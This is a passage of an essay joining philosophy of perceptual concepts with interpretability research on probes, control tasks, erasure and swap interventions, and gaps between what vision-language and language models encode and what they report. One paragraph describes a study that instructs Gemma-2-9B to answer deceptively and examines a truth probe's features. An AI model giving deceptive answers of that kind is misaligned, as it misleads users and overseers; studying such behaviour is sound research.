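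Heck also asks about someone who hallucinates a shade that exists nowhere in nature and that she has never seen before. She seems to experience a definite colour, but there is no sample for "that shade" to pick out.

Settegast (2023), in *Fineness of grain and the hylomorphism of experience*, acknowledges that most philosophers now think McDowell lost this argument, but argues that the objections all rest on confusing the form of experience with its content. On this view, thought and experience can have the same conceptual content, but thought presents it in language and experience presents it through the senses. The rich detail of a colour experience would belong to how it presents its content. But experiences of two shades of red seem to differ in what they show about the chips, and anyone who assigns the detail to form still has to explain this.

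### How a network could refer to a shade as "that"

Someone who thinks "that shade" is thinking about the colour of a chip, not about the state of her visual system. Similarly, a network would not need a concept of its own activations to have a demonstrative concept of shade B. It would need to use those activations to single out the shade, and then do something that counts as thinking about it.

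In a transformer, attention could partly serve as pointing. But the activation for a chip may encode its shape, size and position as well as its shade. For the model to refer to "that shade" rather than "that shape", later steps would have to pick out the shade and use it, for example to choose a matching chip or to work out whether a third chip is darker.

The requirement that the concept outlast the sample is harder to apply. While an earlier chip remains in the model's input, later steps can still draw on the activations it produced. A model that recognises the shade could therefore be comparing the two chips, as a person does with chips side by side. To test for anything like memory, researchers would have to block access to the earlier activations and see whether the model could still recognise the shade from information carried into later steps.

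The colour network with the sorting arm fails well before this point, because it puts shade B in the same tray each time without comparing chips. Responding to a shade the same way twice is different from judging that it is the same shade. In Kelly's example, too, the triangle looked the same all ten times, and only the judgement failed.

A probe would do better on a test like Kelly's. Its weights don't change between showings, so if the activations vary little, it will give shade B the same label ten times out of ten and shade A the other label. Connolly, in *Does Perception Outstrip Our Concepts in Fineness of Grain?*, defines having a concept as the ability to classify things of a type consistently in ideal conditions, and accepts that some machines can do this. By that definition, the probe might have a concept of shade B. But the network would not get the concept from the probe, because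 it has no access to the probe's output.

People sometimes borrow concepts from others. Someone who wrongly thinks that arthritis can affect the thigh may still have the concept of arthritis, because he uses the word to mean whatever doctors mean by it. Kelly argues that demonstrative concepts can't be borrowed, because relying on an expert means thinking of something by description. If researchers told a language model that a probe had detected shade B in its activations, the model could think of shade B as "the shade the probe detected", but this would not give it the thought "that shade".

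Engineers could instead feed the probe's score back into the network and train later steps to use it for matching and comparing shades. The enlarged network might then acquire a demonstrative concept of shade B, but this would not show that the original network had one.

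## Whether the distinction belongs to the network or to the probe

A probe learns from labels that researchers supply, so its accuracy may come partly from the network and partly from the probe's own training. A powerful probe could even learn a distinction that the network never makes. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, also trained the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels to estimate how much a probe can learn by itself.

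### Control tasks

Their probes predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 labels at random, and kept that label wherever the word appeared. If "cat" happened to get "adverb", every "cat" counted as an adverb. Grammar is no help with such labels, so a probe can get them right only by memorising the label for each word. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

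selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scores 95% on the real task and 60% on the control has a selectivity of 35 points. If it scores 90% on the control instead, its selectivity is only 5 points, and it may have reached 95% largely by memorising words.

Hewitt and Liang found gaps of this size in practice. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. An MLP probe, which has an extra layer of computation, scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. On accuracy alone, the MLP probe looks slightly better. Shrinking its extra layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points.

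The MLP probe also often mislabelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, which the linear probe did much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP probe detected the plural ending and the proper noun separately and then combined them. If so, the activations contained two broad distinctions, and the probe produced the finer one. A powerful probe for shade B could similarly combine separate encodings of hue and brightness that the network never brings together.

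Selectivity is more useful for comparing probes than as a pass mark. To memorise a label for each word, a probe must recognise the word, so the control score depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one label in a control task, which makes the control unnaturally easy to memorise.

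### Shuffled labels and untrained networks

A simpler control is to shuffle the labels among all the examples. A probe trained on shuffled labels should do no better than chance on held-out examples, however much it can memorise, because one example's label doesn't help predict another's. Beating this control therefore rules out luck and some mistakes in the set-up, but the probe may still have memorised the labels of individual words. A control task is harder to beat because the held-out text contains many words whose labels the probe could memorise in training.

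The most informative controls test for a specific shortcut that a probe could take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning would lead to success when researchers inserted them elsewhere. Activations from earlier positions succeeded more often, so a probe could have done well just by detecting position. To control for this, the researchers shuffled labels only among activations from the same position. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect, the real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another.

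A probe for line length could rely on the number of tokens instead, since longer lines usually have more of them. A suitable control would test whether the probe can still distinguish 40-character lines from 41-character lines when all the lines have the same number of tokens.

Researchers can also run the probe on an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang used a version of ELMo that kept the trained word inputs but had random settings in the layers that combine words. A linear probe was almost as accurate on this version (96.3%) as on the second layer of the trained model (96.6%). But selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained version and 31.4 for the trained layer, which suggests that the probe on the trained layer relied less on recognising individual words.

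This control matters even more for shades of colour, because an untrained network will usually give slightly different activations for slightly different pictures. If a probe separates two reds as well in the untrained network as in the trained one, the difference was already in the pictures and training did not make it easier to read. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) lists a related control, running the probe on a simpler description of the input. A network can still use information that was already in its input, so neither control shows that the difference goes unused.

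### Correlated properties and the encoding probe

Many words nearly always belong to the same grammatical category, so a probe for the category may only be recognising the words. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, deal with this by reversing the direction of the prediction. An ordinary probe predicts a property from activations. Their encoding probe predicts the activations from a list of properties, and they measure how much of the variation in the activations it fails to predict:

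unexplained variance = 1 − R²

They then drop one property from the list, fit the probe again and see how much the unexplained share grows. Suppose the full list leaves 50% unexplained, and this rises to 60% without word identity or 51% without grammatical category. Category then explains one percentage point that word identity does not, even if an ordinary probe decodes category almost perfectly.

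Shen and colleagues applied both methods to wav2vec2, a speech model trained on unlabelled recordings. At the best layer for each property, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. These scores can't be compared directly, because the two tasks differ in difficulty and in the number of possible answers, so they don't show that the model mainly encodes speaker identity.

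The encoding probe gave the opposite ranking. Removing either the features for speech sounds or the features for acoustic properties such as pitch increased the unexplained share more than removing speaker identity did. The same was true of a version trained further to transcribe speech. In a version trained to identify speakers, the top layers encoded almost nothing but the speaker, yet an ordinary probe could still decode speech sounds from them fairly accurately. A property can therefore be easy to decode even when it makes up a negligible part of the activations.

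In the text model BERT, word identity contributed more than grammar, but grammar also contributed independently, so the ordinary probes for grammar had not been detecting only words.

These rankings depend on which properties researchers think to list and how much detail they give each one. Shen and colleagues also acknowledge that the method is observational and does not show what the model uses. When a distinction is fine, a property's share of the variation is a poor guide to its importance. In the colour network, the second number differs by only 0.2 between the two reds. If the first number ranged from 0 to 10 across all colours, the difference between the reds would account for almost none of the variation, although it alone decides which tray a chip goes into.

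### Stored examples and general distinctions

Even when a decodable property survives these controls, the network may have only memorised separate facts. Children who learn that balls are round and blocks are square also come to expect objects with the same name to share a shape. They can then apply a new object's name to others of the same shape after very few examples. In *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether small language models learn this general expectation.

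The training text consisted of sentences such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing". "Mundi" is a shape word that was always used for blickets, while the words for their colour and texture varied. There were 32 such nouns and 10 shape words. After training, a linear probe on the sixth layer of the largest models recovered each noun's shape 99.2% of the time, compared with 11.5% when the labels were shuffled. The models always chose the correct shape word over a wrong one for these nouns. For nouns absent from the training text, they chose correctly 50–52% of the time, where chance was 50%.

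A probe can reach 99.2% even if the network has only stored 32 separate pairings. The held-out examples were new, but their nouns came from the training text. The probe would have to succeed on new nouns to show that the network had a general distinction, just as someone who has the concept of a square can recognise squares they have never seen. A probe for 41-character lines should also work on kinds of text missing from its training examples, such as computer code or poetry.

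But the result for new nouns is weaker than it looks. The main test gave no example of the new noun, so even a child who expected names to go with shapes could not have known which shape was right. Training had also never adjusted the models' input vectors for those nouns, and the new nouns produced nearly identical activations. When Cacioli substituted the vectors of familiar nouns, the activations became as varied as those for trained nouns.

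In a fairer test, Cacioli also gave the model one sentence about the new noun before asking about it. The correct shape word rose from an average rank of 5.65 to 4.28, but it rose almost as much, to 4.33, when the question was about a different new noun. The sentence had apparently made its shape word more likely in general, without linking it to the noun. Since the models could hardly distinguish the new nouns, this is not strong evidence that they were unable to learn the general rule. The study is better evidence about probes, because it shows that near-perfect decoding is compatible with a model having learned only the individual cases.

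### Erasing and swapping a property

None of these controls shows whether the network uses the distinction. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports controlled tests in which probes accurately decoded properties that the network did not need for its task. To test whether the network uses a distinction, researchers have to change the activations and observe how its behavior responds.

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced a test that works by erasing a property. If u is a direction of length 1 that encodes the property, the simplest way to erase it is to subtract the activation's component along u:

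h′ = h − (u · h)u

In the colour network, u is (0, 1), so shade A's (2.0, 0.9) and shade B's (2.0, 1.1) both become (2.0, 0). The network still outputs "red" for each, but now drops both chips into the left tray. So it was using the second number to choose the tray but not to name the colour.

In real networks, erasing a property may damage other information too. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, erased detailed parts of speech from BERT and measured how often it still predicted the right word. With LEACE, a method that provably removes everything a linear probe could read about a property, accuracy fell from 94.1% to 71.0%. Removing the same number of random directions left accuracy at 94.0%, so the loss came from removing the grammatical information, not just from removing directions.

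An older method removed 765 directions, compared with 45 for LEACE, and accuracy fell further, to 14.6%. Removing 765 random directions reduced accuracy to 4.9%, so the drop was not evidence that BERT used parts of speech. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also supplied the correct labels after the erasure. Accuracy recovered to 96.8% with LEACE but only to 92.2% with the older method, which had destroyed other information too.

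Swapping is often a stronger test than erasing because the researcher predicts a specific new answer, not just a worse one. The researcher replaces the encoding of one value with that of another, as Gurnee and colleagues did with character counts, and checks whether the network behaves as if the new value were true. Researchers can also make swaps with the Jacobian lens, which identifies the words an activation inclines a model to say.

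A swap is evidence only about differences of the size it tests. If changing an encoded count from 40 to 60 moves a line break, the model uses line length, but it might not use the difference between 40 and 41. To test that, a researcher would need a case where one character matters. Suppose the maximum width is 50 characters and the next word takes up 10, including the space before it. The word fits after 40 characters but not after 41, so changing the count from 40 to 41 should cause a line break. If the encoding is noisy, the effect might be only a small change in the probability of a break, detectable over many trials.

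The features a probe reads and the features the network uses may also overlap only partly. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B, which they had instructed to give deceptive answers to questions about factual statements. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the probe's direction into dictionary entries, then ranked the entries once by how closely they matched the probe and once by how much each could shift the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 entries were in the top 100 of both rankings.

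Tiwari and colleagues removed entries that ranked high for both closeness to the probe's direction and influence on the model's answer. Removing 16 such entries reversed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 reversed 27%. Removing entries that ranked high only for closeness to the probe's direction reversed 6%, compared with 1% for random entries. The first group was likely to have a larger effect because its entries were chosen partly for their influence on the answer. However, most of the entries closest to the probe's direction had little influence. Even if a network uses the property a probe detects, it may not use much of what the probe relies on.

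### How interventions can mislead

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) judges an intervention by whether it completely changes the target property and leaves other properties alone. If an erasure is incomplete, the network may still get the information from another source, such as the second copy that Lovering and Pavlick suspected in their image networks. The behaviour then stays the same even though the network depends on the property.

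A failed intervention doesn't establish that a network doesn't use a property, because sometimes no intervention can fully remove the property without also affecting other abilities. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares two models that handle text and images, Chameleon-7B and BAGEL. In Chameleon-7B, intervening on a single direction had a selective effect of 33.2 percentage points on spatial tasks. In BAGEL, a probe also detected the spatial information, but the same kind of intervention had no reliable effect, and removing 16 directions harmed the control tasks too. The paper concludes that BAGEL's spatial information is entangled with its general abilities.

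An intervention can also seem to succeed by creating an effect that the network never produces on its own. Suppose that shade A gives the activation (0, 0) and shade B gives (2, 0), and that a later step drops a chip into the right tray only if the second number is above 0.5. Both chips always go left. A researcher then replaces shade A's value along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) with shade B's. The activation becomes (1, 1), so the chip goes right. The swap has moved information from the first number, which no later step uses, into the second, which is normally the same for every chip, so the result wrongly suggests that the network sorts by shade.

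Replacing shade A's whole activation with shade B's would expose the mistake, because (2, 0) still sends the chip left. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) discusses a real case of this kind that Makelov and colleagues found in a language model. Changing one direction reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 46.7%, whereas swapping the entire output of that MLP step increased it by only 8%. Such a gap suggests a false result but doesn't prove one, since a direction that Makelov and colleagues considered genuine also had a larger effect than the whole swap.

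Researchers disagree about how common such cases are, according to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026). But *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention produce activations unlike those in normal use, and these can trigger pathways that are otherwise inactive. An intervention is more convincing if the altered activation resembles natural ones, and if different methods give the same result.

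### When a correspondence counts as a representation

The experiments rest on a distinction that philosophers also draw. People in machine learning often call any activation a representation, but *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) reserves the word for information encoded in a form the system can exploit.

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, explains why a structural match is not enough for representation. Abdou and colleagues found that words for similar colours produce somewhat similar activations in models trained only on text. But there are so many relations inside and outside a network that some will match by accident. In Shea's example, slight differences in hue between neurons might happen to mirror something in their owner's surroundings. The hues would still represent nothing,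 because nothing in the brain responds to them.

On Williams's account, a correspondence counts as a representation only if the system exploits it. For that, later processing must be sensitive to the internal relations, as Mallory also requires, and the system's success must depend on how well those relations match the external ones. The second condition rules out a chance match between a frog's brain activity and the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's behaviour depends on that activity, the match with the asteroids doesn't help explain how the frog catches flies.

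The second condition also matters when the activations could correspond to either of two structures. The activations for colour words, for example, may match the colours themselves or only the patterns in how people use the words. Williams proposes altering the activations to match one structure more closely than the other, and seeing which change improves the model's performance more. This test works only if the structures differ somewhere. With capital cities, they may differ because "Australia" occurs more often near "Sydney" than near "Canberra", the actual capital.

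What counts as better performance depends on what training rewarded. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone noticed, "Warsaw" would still be a good prediction of what people write about the capital, but it would be false. Williams thinks that a model trained only to predict text succeeds by predicting likely text, whereas training on human ratings can make truth part of its task.

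Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns similar ideas into tests. A set of activations represents a property if it meets three criteria:

- Information: a probe can predict the property from the activations on new inputs.
- Use: reducing that information, while leaving the rest alone, makes the system do worse in the expected way.
- Misrepresentation: the activation can be wrong about an input, so that correcting it improves the output.

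It matters that the output changes in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "The man with the children" with "is" rather than "are". If a researcher erases the information about whether the subject is singular or plural, the probabilities of "is" and "are" should move closer together. If the model switches to "was" instead, its answer may be worse, but "was" is also singular, so the change has nothing to do with number and suggests a side effect.

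For the third criterion, Harding imagines that BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. BERT may have represented "waltzes" as a verb. A researcher could shift the activation until probes classify the word as a noun. If BERT then becomes more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical, the original activation probably misrepresented the word.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) disputes two parts of this account. It argues that tying representation to a particular task makes claims about representation less general, and it rejects the misrepresentation criterion, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still support success. Others think that information and use are not enough for representation. As Millière and Buckner explain, if a frog's neural state responds to flies and sometimes to bees, it might represent flies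 and misrepresent the bees, or it might represent "fly or bee" accurately in both cases. The usual way to decide is to ask what evolution or training selected the state to detect.

### Whether use is enough for a concept

The colour network with the sorting arm can meet all of Harding's criteria. A probe reads the shade from the second number, and erasing that number spoils the sorting. If glare pushes shade A's second number up to 1.1, the chip lands in the wrong tray, and resetting the number to 0.9 corrects the mistake. If training selected the number for sorting shades, that function also makes 1.1 the wrong value for shade A. The network then represents the shade rather than merely containing information about it.

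Connolly's definition requires only consistent classification, so by that definition the network might have the concept of each shade too. But by the same reasoning, everyone whose visual system registers zero-crossings would have a concept of them, and few people do. Harding's criteria are explicitly about what parts of a system represent, and a part can represent something that the whole system has no concept of.

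A defender of the permissive view could reply that the visual system has the concept, even if the person does not. This is consistent, but it no longer ties having a concept to what the model as a whole can do with it. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) draw a similar distinction. They argue that language models satisfy key conditions of several theories of representation, but find the evidence inconclusive on whether the models have minds, with beliefs, desires and intentions.

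A person or model can have a concept without using it in a particular task. People still know what a pyramid is while they are cooking, and a model might use line length when it formats a table but not when it translates a poem. If erasing line length from the model's activations leaves the translation unchanged, that shows only that the model did not need it for that translation.

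## What models encode but fail to report

The colour network separates shades A and B internally but outputs "red" for both. Similarly, in many real models, a probe can read a distinction from the activations that the model gets wrong when asked. How much this mismatch reveals depends on whether the comparison is fair. Ideally, researchers give the probe and the model the same question, inputs and possible answers.

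Most of these studies use vision-language models, which take both images and text. In a typical model, a vision encoder turns the image into activations, a projection converts them into a form the language model can process, and the language model writes the answer. Researchers can train a probe at each stage to see where accuracy drops.

### Dog breeds and bird species

In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested several models at these stages. They asked each model to name the main object in a photograph, choosing from a list of answers in the question. Some photographs showed everyday objects, and others showed dog breeds or bird species. Guessing would score 6.6% on each set. The table gives the accuracy of linear probes at three stages, followed by the accuracy of the model's written answers.

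| Model | Images | Vision encoder | Projection | Language model's output | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | Objects | 98.0% | 99.0% | 57.3% | 38.0% |
| BLIP-2 | Dogs | 93.6% | 92.0% | 58.1% | 23.5% |
| InstructBLIP | Objects | 98.0% | 98.6% | 95.0% | 70.0% |
| InstructBLIP | Dogs | 93.6% | 92.6% | 28.5% | 12.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Objects | 96.8% | 95.8% | 91.1% | 90.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Dogs | 91.9% | 88.7% | 25.9% | 19.9% |
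| LLaVA-NEXT | Objects | 97.3% | 96.6% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| LLaVA-NEXT | Dogs | 90.4% | 87.2% | 37.5% | 31.0% |

BLIP-2's fall from 98% to 38% was on broad categories such as dogs and cats, so it is weak evidence about fine distinctions. LLaVA-1.5 is a better example, because it named everyday objects almost as accurately as the probes did but got only 19.9% of dog breeds right. A probe on its vision encoder got 91.9%. Vicuna, a language model that was not given the images, got 11.6% on the same questions, so the images helped LLaVA-1.5 very little. For birds, probe accuracy was 92.2% for both LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, but the models themselves got only 34.6% and 13.0%.

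The projection kept most of the information about breeds, and the large drop came in the language model. Even a probe on the output of LLaVA-1.5's language model could identify only about a quarter of the breeds. By contrast, a probe on the output of InstructBLIP's language model still identified 60.7% of bird species, although much of that information did not appear in the model's answers.

The gap was smaller for counting one to four objects, where LLaVA-1.5's probe scored 93.0% and its answers 81.0%. The gap reversed on questions about whether one object was above, below, left or right of another. A probe on the vision encoder of the larger, 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 scored only 50.5%, against 25% for guessing, but the model answered correctly 74.0% of the time. Chandhok and colleagues attribute the weak probe results to the vision encoder and the better answers to later training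 on spatial questions. But later training can't restore information that the encoder has discarded, and Vicuna scored only 25.6% without the pictures. The probe must therefore have missed something that the language model could use, probably because it read an average over all positions in the image, which makes it hard to tell where each object is.

### Arrows and data points

Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, tested models on simple drawings of five labelled shapes, called nodes, joined by arrows. Their main model, Qwen3-VL 8B, named the colour of node A correctly 95.5% of the time, where guessing would give 12.5%. On three other questions, guessing would give 50%. The model scored 81.2% on whether A and B were joined, 53.9% on which way the arrow pointed, and 55.9% on whether a path led from A to B through another node. Three other models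 scored within one percentage point of chance on the arrow's direction.

At first, a probe for the colour of node A scored 100% at some positions by reading the colour of whichever node was there. To prevent this shortcut, the researchers added drawings without a node A, for which the correct output was that node A was absent.

The probes for direction stayed close to chance in the vision encoder, but in the language model their accuracy rose sharply at the words in the question that name the two nodes. Once the question specified the nodes, the language model had apparently collected the relevant information from the picture, yet its answers were hardly better than guesses. The evidence for longer paths is weaker, because Yoshida and colleagues count a property as decodable if a probe beats chance at all, and the probes for paths only just did. They also score each layer by its best position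 in the picture, and the best of many positions can beat chance by luck.

To test whether the model used the information the probes decoded, the researchers replaced the activations at positions where a probe succeeded with an average activation. At the first layer of the language model, this reduced accuracy on the shape of node A by 52 points more than the same replacement at random positions. The test was inconclusive for direction, because accuracy was already near chance and could not fall much further.

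Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, found a similar problem when they tested three models on scatter plots with one to 16 coloured shapes. All three always counted one point correctly and never counted 16 correctly. Even when a model gave a wrong answer, a probe could recover the correct coordinates from the model's vision encoder. The researchers tested the probes on coordinate pairs missing from their training examples, so the probes had not just memorised positions.

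Tartaglini and colleagues also gave the models the correct coordinates as text. This helped considerably on tasks involving one or a few points, which suggests that the models could do the arithmetic but failed to get the coordinates from the picture into words. On tasks about patterns across many points, such as correlations, the coordinates generally made the answers worse, so missing coordinates can't be the only reason the models failed there.

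### Small changes of state

*STATUS Bench* makes its comparison without training a probe. It contains 404 pairs of video frames that show the same object in two states, such as a door slightly open and fully open. The model sees one frame at a time and chooses between two descriptions. Strict scoring counts a pair as correct only if the model gets both frames right, which would happen 25% of the time by guessing. GPT-4o did best of the eight models tested, at 32.7%, but fell to 22.3% on pairs that differed only slightly.

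In 92.67% of the errors, the model gave the same letter for both frames. For example, it might give option A a probability of 0.70 for the first frame and 0.55 for the second. It would then answer "A" both times, even though its probabilities for the two frames differ. When the researchers instead assigned A to the frame with the higher probability, strict accuracy rose to 73.76%.

This figure overstates how often the model could tell the frames apart, because the new rule always assigns one A and one B, and guessing would then be right half the time. If the model distinguishes a share k of the pairs and guesses on the rest, its expected score is

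k + (1 − k)/2

A score of 73.76% corresponds to a k of about 48%, which is still a substantial share. Because nobody trained a classifier on the activations, the information can't have come from a probe's training.

### A comparison of two different questions

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, reports what looks like an even larger gap. Zhang blurred the part of each picture that a question was about and measured how much this changed the model's probabilities for the next word. On 83 examples where Qwen3-VL's probabilities hardly changed, probes on the vision encoders of six models told blurred pictures from clean ones with 0.72 to 0.79 accuracy (chance is 0.5). The models' most likely next word changed in only 2% to 11% of these examples. Subtracting this rate from the probe accuracy gives a gap of 0.66 to 0.71 for every model.

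But the probe had to detect blur, while the models had to answer questions about what the pictures showed. A blurred picture of a dog still shows a dog, so an unchanged answer is often correct. On one benchmark, Qwen3-VL was right about 90% of the time on the fifth of examples where blurring affected the model least. Subtracting one figure from the other is also misleading, because a probe that guessed at random and a model that never changed its answer would still produce a gap of 0.5. The experiment shows that the encoders register a change that often has no effect on the answer. Testing whether the models can report that change would require asking them whether the picture is blurred.

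### Requests and machine faults

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can identify what a user's request requires. Each request had three labels: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs processing beyond a simple lookup, and whether it changes anything in the world, such as by booking a flight. The labels define eight classes, so guessing would get all three right 12.5% of the time. The researchers trained linear probes on 1,600 requests and tested them on 920 others. They also asked the models to label the same 920 requests, giving them definitions of the labels and four worked examples.

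| Model | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0% | 68.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.5% | 59.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.8% | 69.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 92.5% | 54.3% |

For Llama 3.1 8B, only the probe was right on 29.6% of the requests, and only the model's answer was right on 3.6%. This gap isn't enough to show that the model has concepts of these requirements that it can't express. Choo and colleagues also trained classifiers on the text of the requests alone. One that used only words, word pairs and short strings of letters scored 86.0%, higher than any of the four models' answers. It did so by learning from 1,600 labelled examples how the researchers sort requests, not by having concepts the models lacked.

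The activations contain more information than the text classifiers could find. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the Llama probe scored 60.5%, while the text classifiers scored between 36% and 39%. One of these requests states how many cables are listed in a report titled "Current Stock" and then asks for that number. The title suggests a need for live data, but the request already contains the answer. Still, on the ordinary test, text alone could account for about 18 points of the 26-point gap between Llama's answers and its probe.

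The size of the gap also varied by label. Llama's answers about whether a request changes anything in the world were 98.0% accurate, close to the probe's 99.2%. The prompt for this label included a rule to go by the verb in the request, so that "find a hotel" does not count as a booking. On whether a request needs outside information, the model scored 78.8% and the probe 97.3%. For this label, the model had to judge what it could answer from its own knowledge, so it may have used a different standard from the researchers.

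*FactoryBench* (2026) includes a similar comparison for Qwen3-4B, using sensor readings from industrial robots. A probe detected whether a robot had a fault with 83% accuracy. The model itself was right only 37% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, because it always reported a fault and most of the robots were healthy. However, a probe on an untrained network of the same design scored 84%, and a classifier using only simple statistics of the readings scored 83%. Training had therefore not made faults easier to detect.

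The probe did worse at telling six types of fault apart. It averaged 45% accuracy over three runs, while the model scored 13% and guessing would give about 17%. The probe again did better than the model's own answers, but it did no better than a probe on the untrained network, so there is no sign that the network had learned the distinction.

### Explanations of the gap

If information gets lost on the way to the answer, probes at later stages should do worse. This happened with LLaVA-1.5 on the dog breeds and when Yoshida and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL on flowcharts. In the flowchart test, probes at the words of the question could decode an arrow's direction from the middle layers but not from the last layer, and the model's answers were exactly at chance. In the simpler drawings, the direction stayed decodable up to the last layer, but the model still didn't turn it into a correct answer.

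A falling probe score doesn't prove that the model has lost the information, which may have moved to other positions or taken a form that a linear probe can't read. Tartaglini and colleagues obtained separate evidence by giving the model the missing coordinates as text. Its answers improved, which showed that the later steps worked once they had this information.

A poor prompt would explain the gap between probe accuracy and a model's answers if rewording the question or training the model to follow instructions closed that gap. InstructBLIP is a version of BLIP-2 trained to follow instructions. On everyday objects it scored 70.0% against BLIP-2's 38.0%, although probes on the two vision encoders were equally accurate. BLIP-2 probably recognised many objects but failed to follow the question. This explanation doesn't work for dog breeds, where InstructBLIP scored lower than BLIP-2.

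A model may also follow the question but favour one answer. In *STATUS Bench* many models kept choosing the same letter, and Qwen3-4B reported a fault in every robot. Accuracy is then a poor measure of what the model can distinguish. Researchers can instead compare the probability of "yes" across inputs, as *STATUS Bench* did with its two letters. If Qwen3-4B gave "yes" a higher probability for faulty robots than for healthy ones, its output probabilities would distinguish them even though its answers did not.

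A missing word probably doesn't explain any of these results. The vision-language models could choose from a list of breeds or colours, and Chandhok and colleagues cite evidence that language models can identify narrow categories well from text alone. This explanation matters more for the two shades of red, which have no separate names. Researchers could test it fairly by showing a model three chips and asking which two match, which requires no name for either shade.

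Finally, the probe may do better because researchers trained it on the task. A probe for dog breeds learns from labelled photographs which patterns go with which name, while the model relies on its earlier training. According to Chandhok and colleagues, only 0.17% of the examples used to train LLaVA-1.5 to answer questions about images concerned dog breeds. *Structured but Silent* uses text classifiers to measure how well a system can do with labelled examples but no access to the model. Another check would be to train the probe on only the four examples in the model's prompt, or to train the model on the probe's 1,600.

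### How the tested models compare with current ones

Most of these results come from fairly small open models. The language models had between 4 and 9 billion parameters, and the largest vision-language model had 34 billion. Training a probe requires access to activations, which outside researchers don't have for the leading companies' models. *STATUS Bench* included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but both are far behind the strongest models of late 2026, and none of these studies tested a model of that generation.

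Some evidence suggests that the gap shrinks as models improve. When Chandhok and colleagues tested versions of LLaVA-NEXT with 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters, the model's accuracy on dog breeds rose from 31.0% to 36.9% and then 49.4%, while the accuracy of the probe on the vision encoder stayed at about 90%. The strongest current models may well name these breeds correctly. If so, the particular failures in these studies are out of date, but the older models still encoded distinctions that they failed to report.

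### Whether training reveals a concept or creates one

If the gap between what a model encodes and what it reports closes after researchers improve the prompt or train the model briefly, the model may have had the concept all along, or it may have just acquired it. Similarly, a traveller who doesn't answer a question in French may have misheard it and only need it repeated. If he has never learned French, he needs lessons. If he spoke it as a child, he may need only a few lessons to get it back.

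A better prompt does not change the network's weights, so an ability that appears with new wording was probably there before, unless the prompt taught the distinction, for instance by showing labelled photographs of two breeds. The comparison of probabilities in *STATUS Bench* avoids this problem because the model received no extra information. But it shows only that the output was sensitive to the difference between the frames, not that the model could use that difference to answer.

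Yoshida and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL on 4,900 of their diagram questions. In one version, they trained only the language model and left the vision encoder unchanged. Accuracy on the arrow's direction rose from 53.9% to 70.8%, while the probe results stayed much the same. They infer that the model already encoded the information and that training mainly taught it to use that information, though they acknowledge that their probes may have missed some changes.

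This is good evidence that the model did not need a new way of encoding arrows, but much weaker evidence that it already had the concept of an arrow's direction. Peacocke's child can likewise see pyramids before she has the concept of a pyramid. Since the probe results barely changed, the improvement must have come from something the probes don't measure, such as how later steps use the information. On the permissive view, the model had the concept before training. If having a concept requires being able to use it in thought, training may have added that ability.

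Training a model on some distinctions and testing it on others would help show whether it had lacked a concept or only practice with the kind of question. Yoshida and colleagues included questions about direction in the training examples, so the model could have learned the distinction from them. If they had trained it only on questions about colour and shape, and its answers about direction had also improved, it would most likely have lacked practice, not the concept. InstructBLIP's general training in following instructions improved its answers about everyday objects but not about dog breeds.

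The amount of training a model needs to report a distinction is also informative. Researchers could train a new classifier on the same activations and compare how many examples it needs with how many the model needs. If the model needs far fewer, it is probably drawing on something it had already learned, but if it needs just as many, the training is probably building the ability. Training hardly closes some gaps between what models encode and what they report. Tartaglini and colleagues found that models still made errors after being trained on the researchers' scatter plots. After training on 13 million descriptions of objects and their changes, Qwen2.5-VL got both frames right in 33.9% of the pairs in *STATUS Bench*, up from 18.3%, but it passed all the benchmark's tests on only 7.2%, up from 5.5%.

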